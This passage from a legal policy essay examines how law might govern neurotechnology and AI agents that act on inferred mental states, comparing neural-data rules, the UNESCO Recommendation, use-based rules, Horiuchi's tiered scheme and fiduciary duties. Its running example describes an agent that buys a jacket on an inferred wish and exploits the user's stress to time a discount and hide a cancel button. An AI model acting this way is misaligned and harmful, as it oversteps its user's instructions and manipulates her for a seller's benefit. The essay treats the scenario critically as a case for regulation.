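The user is the best judge of *k*, which is a reason to let her set the rules. Feng and colleagues describe agents that let users specify when the agent should ask for approval, and recommend that these rules override any setting that lets an agent approve its own actions. A user might let the agent buy groceries up to $60 from her usual shop and require it to ask before doing anything else. This resembles the consent to each category of action in Vermont's original bill, except that she chooses the limits.

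The European Law Institute's Article 6 permits a second approach, in which the assistant announces what it will do and proceeds unless the consumer objects. She doesn't have to do anything to approve the action, but her silence is weak evidence that she agreed, because she may have been asleep or unable to answer. A court should therefore give silence less weight than a confirmation. The approach works better for a jacket order, which can wait until the evening for an objection, than for conversation, where the user may reasonably prefer an occasional wrong word to a pause before every remark.

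## Should the law attach to the signal, the inference or the action?

Liability rules determine who pays for the jacket after it arrives. To prevent the purchase, a legislature would have to decide what brings a system under its rules. This could be the signal that a sensor records, the inference that software draws from it, the purpose for which a company uses the inference, or the action that follows. Each option has its defenders and would have changed a different part of the woman's week.

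### Special rules for neural data

The case for singling out neural data begins with how devices collect it. An implant requires surgery, and its user can't take it off when she wants privacy. Horiuchi thinks a rule limited to neural data is too narrow, but accepts that recording from the nervous system can be invasive, closely tied to the body and hard to avoid, and that the same device may also intervene in real time.

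People also have less control over their brain activity than over their words, as the decoding of memorized arrows in the inner-speech experiments showed. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that implants can translate neural signals into intended movements, emotions or speech, and that consumer devices worn on the scalp can infer attention, emotion and even sexual orientation. As in the neurorights dispute, the argument is much stronger for implants than for consumer headsets. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* argues that neural data has unique features that create new risks, but that this only begins the debate about whether existing law can deal with them.

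A rule about neural data is also fairly easy to apply, because a company knows whether its product measures nerves but may not know everything that software could infer from its customers' typing. Horiuchi adds that limiting the rule to neural data keeps "mental privacy" from covering every impression one person forms of another. The boundary is least clear for signals measured at the wrist, where the state laws that Victory compares differ.

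The main weakness of attaching the law to the signal is that a company can often reach the same conclusion from other data. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. In one version the score comes from a wearable brain sensor, and in the other from the applicant's writing and old posts. The label, the accuracy and the job at stake are the same, but a neural-data law would cover only the version with the sensor. Such inferences are plausible without neural data, and Horiuchi cites a study by Balliu and colleagues that used passively collected smartphone data to predict changes in the severity of people's depression.

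The second company in the invented example could likewise drop the wristband and rely on gaze and voice. Laws limited to neural data would no longer apply, but the jacket would still arrive. Defenders can answer that an incomplete law still protects people from the most intrusive sensors, and that legislators can close the gap later. This is reasonable for implants, but for glasses that already have a camera and a microphone, a neural-data rule mainly affects which sensor the maker uses.

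### Rules for inferences about the mind

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has adopted a much wider approach. Its General Conference passed the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Horiuchi explains the paragraphs that matter most here:

- **Paragraph 17** applies the same ethical principles to neural, "indirect neural" and non-neural data whenever they allow inferences about mental states.
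- **Paragraph 83** recommends flexible rules with tiers that depend on risk.
- **Paragraphs 85 and 86** ask governments to consider treating all such data as sensitive. They also address companies that tie access to goods or services to the data, share it without a proper legal basis or explicit opt-in, or use it for targeted advertising without free and informed consent.

The *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) from EBRAINS, a European organization for brain research, lists eye tracking, heart-rate monitors and facial analysis as sources of indirect neural data. The woman's glasses would therefore be covered, and nobody would need to decide whether her wristband measures nerves or muscles. The provision on advertising fits Thursday's discount well, because the agent timed it to her stress without her agreement. But the Recommendation doesn't bind governments or companies. Stanford Law School's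 *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) describes the Recommendation's value as a shared baseline that encourages countries to reform their own laws.

In *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) propose a legal category with a similar purpose, "cognitive biometric data". It includes neural measurements and other physiological and behavioral data from which software can infer what someone thinks, feels or wants. Ienca and Farahany also helped draft the UNESCO text, whose first version used the term. The paper compares raw signals to ink on paper, which conveys meaning only once someone arranges it. An eye movement means little by itself, but software can combine it with what was on the screen to estimate what the wearer liked.

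Magee and colleagues' review of 17 companies' privacy policies shows why they don't want the law to depend on the type of sensor. All the makers of BCIs and fitness wearables collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances. Five of the six makers of virtual- and augmented-reality devices either did the same or had policies vague enough to permit it. The exception, Magic Leap, promised to process biometric information on the headset and never collect it. Nine companies said they shared de-identified or combined data with others. Magee and colleagues want stricter controls on that data too, because someone might re-identify it or use it to draw sensitive conclusions.

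Some support also comes from industry. In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) call for protection against inferences, whichever technology is used to make them. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial reason to prefer rules that also bind companies selling watches and glasses.

A category this wide covers ordinary commands, which is also the problem with a literal reading of the EU AI Act. The muscle data from Monday's shoe command would be as sensitive as the data used for Thursday's stress estimate. Magee and colleagues could reply that a company can still process sensitive data, including a command, after getting consent. But then a person who speaks through an implant would have to agree to a special procedure to do what others do by talking.

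Widening the category of protected data may not solve the problem either. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but not enough, and extends that argument to every list of sensitive data. The retailer Target once identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and cotton balls. Solove also cites research that used Facebook likes to infer people's drug use with 65% accuracy, their political party with 85% and their race with 95%. If purchases and likes can reveal such things, deciding which data is sensitive becomes nearly impossible. Cognitive biometric data would have the same boundary problem, since a company that could no longer freely use a person's gaze might learn nearly as much from their shopping history.

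Solove also criticizes consent, because a privacy notice describes the data a company collects, but the company may later infer things that neither the notice nor the customer anticipated. Stanford Law School's article raises a similar doubt about systems that produce probabilities about mental states, which people may not fully understand or control. The woman with the glasses consented once, and that consent covered a purchase she wanted, one she didn't want and an attempt to keep her from canceling.

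Consent would work better if the form named the actions the system may take, whatever category of data it uses. Most people can judge whether to let a system buy things without asking them, but few can judge what follows from letting a company process "muscle activity".

### Rules for uses

José M. Muñoz, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants the law to focus on how people use neural data. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), he argues that this would protect both basic researchers and the people whose data they study without halting science. He is concerned that a university that combines recordings from several states now has to work out which of them count as neural data in each state, even if they all serve the same harmless study.

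Muñoz draws on the Chilean lawsuit, in which he contributed to an amicus brief (a submission from an outsider to the case) supporting Girardi. Girardi's complaint was largely about how Emotiv might use his recordings. But the court also required officials to examine the headset, partly because of what it recorded, so the judgment only partly supports a rule about uses.

The source of the data doesn't show how it will be used. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes an October 2026 paper from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, that treats neural data as a resource for research, product development and personalization. The same EEG recording could help researchers study epilepsy and help a company select advertisements.

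Addis, Glube and colleagues (2026), in *Open sharing of data at a Canadian neuroscience institute*, examined documents from 244 studies at an institute in a geriatric hospital. Just over half of the studies planned to share their data. In 33 studies that made sharing optional, more than 98% of 2,912 participants agreed to let others use their data for unspecified future purposes. This suggests that consent rules would deprive such an institute of very little research data. However, these people had already volunteered for research, so customers of a headset company might answer differently. Consent to unspecified uses is also close to what Chile's Supreme Court refused to accept from Emotiv, so a use-based law would have to state when such broad consent is valid.

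In the shopping example, a rule about uses could let companies use bodily signals to carry out commands but forbid them to make purchases based on inferred wishes or time offers based on inferred stress. It would apply equally to signals from muscles, gaze and voice. Much would depend on who defines the permitted uses. If companies do, they will define them broadly. Magee and colleagues found purposes such as "performance management and product enhancement", and HTC's policy included understanding customers and their preferences. A company with that policy could argue that it covered buying the jacket.

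The legislature could write the list instead, but the list would miss uses that nobody has thought of yet. It could cover those gaps by adding a general standard, such as what an average consumer would expect. An investigator would still need the company's internal records to find out what the company used a score for, especially if the system erased the score a second later.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks the focus on data is too narrow. In *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, September 2026), it asks governments to regulate the whole arrangement of devices, models, cloud services and business practices, because these systems may infer hidden mental states, adapt to a person and influence them through continuous feedback. The group acknowledges that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed, and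 it wants rules in proportion to both present and plausible future capabilities.

### Horiuchi's hybrid

Horiuchi proposes a more exact scheme. An inference about someone's mind brings a system under the rules, but the strictest rules depend on what the system or its operator then does. The scheme applies when three conditions hold:

- Technology produces or materially shapes a score, label, alert or other representation, or someone has configured it to do so.
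- Someone presents or treats the result as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or decides.
- The result can reasonably be linked to an identifiable person.

The result doesn't have to be true, and renaming it doesn't exempt the company. The score "wants this item, 0.82" qualifies because the second company treats it as evidence that the shopper intends to buy, and would still qualify if called "engagement". The source doesn't matter either. Software that took the shopper's murmured "nice" as evidence of desire would be covered, although the word itself arguably isn't biometric data under the EU AI Act.

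The exclusions include raw heart-rate readings, a person's unaided judgment of someone else, and recommendations based only on what a customer has openly chosen or done. Research results about groups are also excluded if nobody can reasonably link them to individuals or uses them to act on individuals. That exclusion would address some of Muñoz's concern.

Horiuchi attaches separate duties to collecting and eliciting the signals, to the resulting inference, and to its use. Meeting a later duty doesn't excuse breaking an earlier one. For example, if the glasses secretly tested the woman's reactions by showing her products, asking her to confirm a purchase afterward wouldn't make the test acceptable.

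Companies would also record how each kind of inference was produced, including the task, the calibration, whether people cooperated or resisted, and the intended setting. If the developers had trained the decoder only on prompted pinches, a regulator could see from this record that they had no evidence about slight, unprompted tension.

The scheme treats accuracy and power as separate problems. The system made the jacket purchase because it misjudged what a signal meant, and a better decoder would have prevented that. On Thursday, the agent could time its offer so well because the inference was correct, so a better decoder would have made the manipulation more effective.

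### Seven questions about the purchasing agent

Horiuchi's seven questions determine how strictly to regulate a system. The table applies them to the three events.

| Question | If yes | Shoes | Jacket | Cancel button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the three conditions hold? | The scheme applies | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is there a closed-loop intervention without valid consent? | Presumptive prohibition | No | Probably not | Arguable |
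| 3. Is the inference or its use hidden from her? | Prohibition in some combinations | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Does it inform a major decision, such as hiring or credit? | Tier 3 | No | No | No |
| 5. Would refusing cost her something important that she can't get elsewhere? | Tier 3 | No | No | No |
| 6. Is there invasive sensing, continuous monitoring or a special vulnerability? | At least Tier 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
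| 7. Could an error be serious and hard to reverse? | Tier 3 | No | No | No |
| **Result** | | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2, or prohibited |

Tier 1 is for voluntary, local uses such as a mood diary on a phone, and mainly requires a plain explanation, notice and a way to delete the data. Tier 2 adds explicit and renewable permission, separate controls over sensing and inference, an accessible way to pause, and tests of whether the inference is valid for its stated use. Tier 3 adds independent review, documented thresholds and validation for the actual use. Where an error could be serious, it also requires safe failure, an emergency stop and incident reports.

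A presumptive prohibition allows only narrow exceptions. Anyone seeking an exception must show that it is legally authorized, necessary, independently approved and time-limited, and that no less restrictive alternative exists. A guardian's consent to a closed-loop intervention would count only if the person under guardianship lacked the capacity to make that particular choice and the intervention was the least restrictive one available.

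The shoe purchase falls under Tier 2 because the wristband monitors its wearer continuously, even though she gave a clear command. The agent bought the jacket based on an inferred wish, without a human decision. But Horiuchi's ban on closed loops covers only interventions in the body, medical treatment, effective communication or the setting in which someone makes a consequential choice. The jacket purchase changed none of these, unless a regulator counted the order as a communication made in her place.

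The other route to prohibition does not cover the purchase either. It requires a hidden or coercive practice, a "core attribute" such as mental health or political commitment, and either a major decision or manipulation tailored to the person. The practice was hidden, but wanting a jacket is a passing preference, which Horiuchi expressly excludes.

Tier 2 could still have prevented the purchase. A default spending limit isn't explicit permission, and separate controls would have let the woman keep the pinch and switch off inferred wishes. But if she had knowingly left inferred wishes on, nothing in Tier 2 would clearly have required the agent to confirm each purchase.

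Her agent can also send messages from her accounts. If it misread a twitch and sent her employer a resignation, the error could be serious and hard to undo. The whole system might therefore belong in Tier 3 even though the jacket alone doesn't put it there. This is a strength of the scheme, because connecting the same wristband to a more powerful agent would increase the makers' duties.

Thursday is the hardest case. Moving a button is normally a low-impact layout change that the closed-loop ban does not cover, but moving it to exploit someone's hesitation is prohibited if the choice is consequential. Horiuchi gives no test for whether a monthly subscription is consequential. The agent's conduct closely fits the definition of tailored manipulation, but momentary stress is probably not a core attribute. If the same agent had inferred a gambling addiction and secretly used it to keep someone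 betting, the scheme would prohibit it.

### Vague terms and the cost to assistive technology

Horiuchi concedes that the thresholds are provisional and unvalidated. Evidence might eventually favor two tiers or four. Companies might also classify their own products strategically, and Horiuchi replies that regulators can issue examples, require written reasons and reclassify a product when its use changes. This would help, but requiring written reasons would achieve little if the regulator lacked the staff to review them. Horiuchi says that a jurisdiction that cannot provide competent review should not authorize riskier practices just because a decision tree exists.

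The scheme also has a gap, because its ban on closed loops applies only if the system first infers something about the person's mind. Medtronic's adaptive stimulator adjusts its current according to a brain rhythm linked to movement symptoms, so it may fall outside the scheme altogether. This matters little for a device that medical regulators already examine, but it would matter more for a consumer product that altered brain activity according to a fixed physiological signal without estimating a mood or an intention.

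For disabled users, the main question is whether the benefits of the duties outweigh the burdens. An accessibility device doesn't count as a closed-loop intervention under Horiuchi's ban just because it responds to commands, but the tiers still apply to it. A speech implant starts at Tier 2 because it is invasive, and it could reach Tier 3 if a wrong message might do lasting harm. Some of the duties clearly help the user. For example, Tier 2 requires makers of devices closely integrated with the body to plan for maintenance and continued function, which matters a great deal to someone who would lose her voice if the company closed.

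A small company that makes an EEG speller would find the same requirements much harder to meet. Regulators could make this easier by accepting simpler evidence for deliberate commands, because developers can check those with prompted tests.

### Regulating only the action

Horiuchi regards rules aimed only at activities and uses as the most serious alternative to the scheme. For purchases, such a rule could simply bar an agent from spending a person's money without a deliberate command or a confirmation. A regulator would not have to define neural data or decide what counts as a mental state. The rule would allow the shoe purchase and block the jacket purchase, whether the system had relied on muscle signals, gaze or an old shopping list. It would work even if the wristband erased its data immediately.

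Horiuchi agrees that action rules should take priority wherever a legislature can define the harmful act directly and impose the necessary duties on the responsible company. But Horiuchi keeps duties on the inference as well, because action rules come too late for some problems. The device company could sell the woman's stress scores to an insurer without any agent acting on them. If the insurer later raised her premium, she would need to know where the scores came from and how to challenge them.

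Action rules also work less well when the harmful act resembles an ordinary one. A legislature can ban hidden cancel buttons whether or not the seller uses sensors, but it can hardly ban discounts. A discount that expires in two minutes looks the same whether the seller offers it to every customer or only to those who sound hesitant. A rule that distinguishes the two has to depend on why the agent made the offer and for whose benefit.

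### Duties of loyalty

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose fiduciary duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality for AI that interprets a person's brain signals. These duties would require the AI to work entirely for that person's benefit. They want developers to build the duties into the system through its training and a "guardian model", and they want legislation, oversight bodies and changes in corporate governance to support the duties.

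Under such a duty, a careful agent that was unsure whether its user wanted the jacket would ask her. A duty of confidentiality would limit what the device company could do with her stress scores. On Thursday, the company that ran the agent would have breached its duty of loyalty by using her hesitation for the seller's benefit. She wouldn't need to show that a subscription is a consequential choice or that she suffered significant harm. Courts in the United States and England can order a disloyal fiduciary to give up its profit even if the client lost nothing. In the earlier calculation, a company gained €3 million from customers who lost at most €30 each. If it owed them a duty of loyalty, a court could order it to give up that gain.

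Critics can fairly object that nobody knows what "her benefit" means. An agent that refused to order cigarettes, or shoes it predicted she couldn't afford, might be defended as loyal. The best answer is that an agent can be loyal without deciding what is good for its user. Lawyers generally pursue the goals their clients choose and avoid conflicts of interest, and a court can usually tell whether an agent was following its user's instructions or earning a commission. This answer is less useful when the user has given no instruction and the agent acts on signals she isn't aware of, as with the robotic arm that responds to preparatory brain activity.

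The proposal also starts from brain data, so a company might avoid the duties by switching to a camera. But the reason for the duties is that users can't check how a system interprets their signals, and this applies equally to gaze and voice. A legislature could therefore attach the duties to any agent that acts on inferred wishes. It would have to impose them on the companies that run the agents, because software can't pay compensation. The duty of loyalty matters most when a seller pays the company that runs the agent.

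Companies would probably ask customers to waive the duty during setup. A legislature could refuse to recognize such waivers, at least for conflicts of interest that users have no practical way to detect. The woman with the glasses could buy another brand, but someone who speaks through an implant might need another operation to change suppliers. She could hardly refuse a waiver if the company required it for her to keep her voice.
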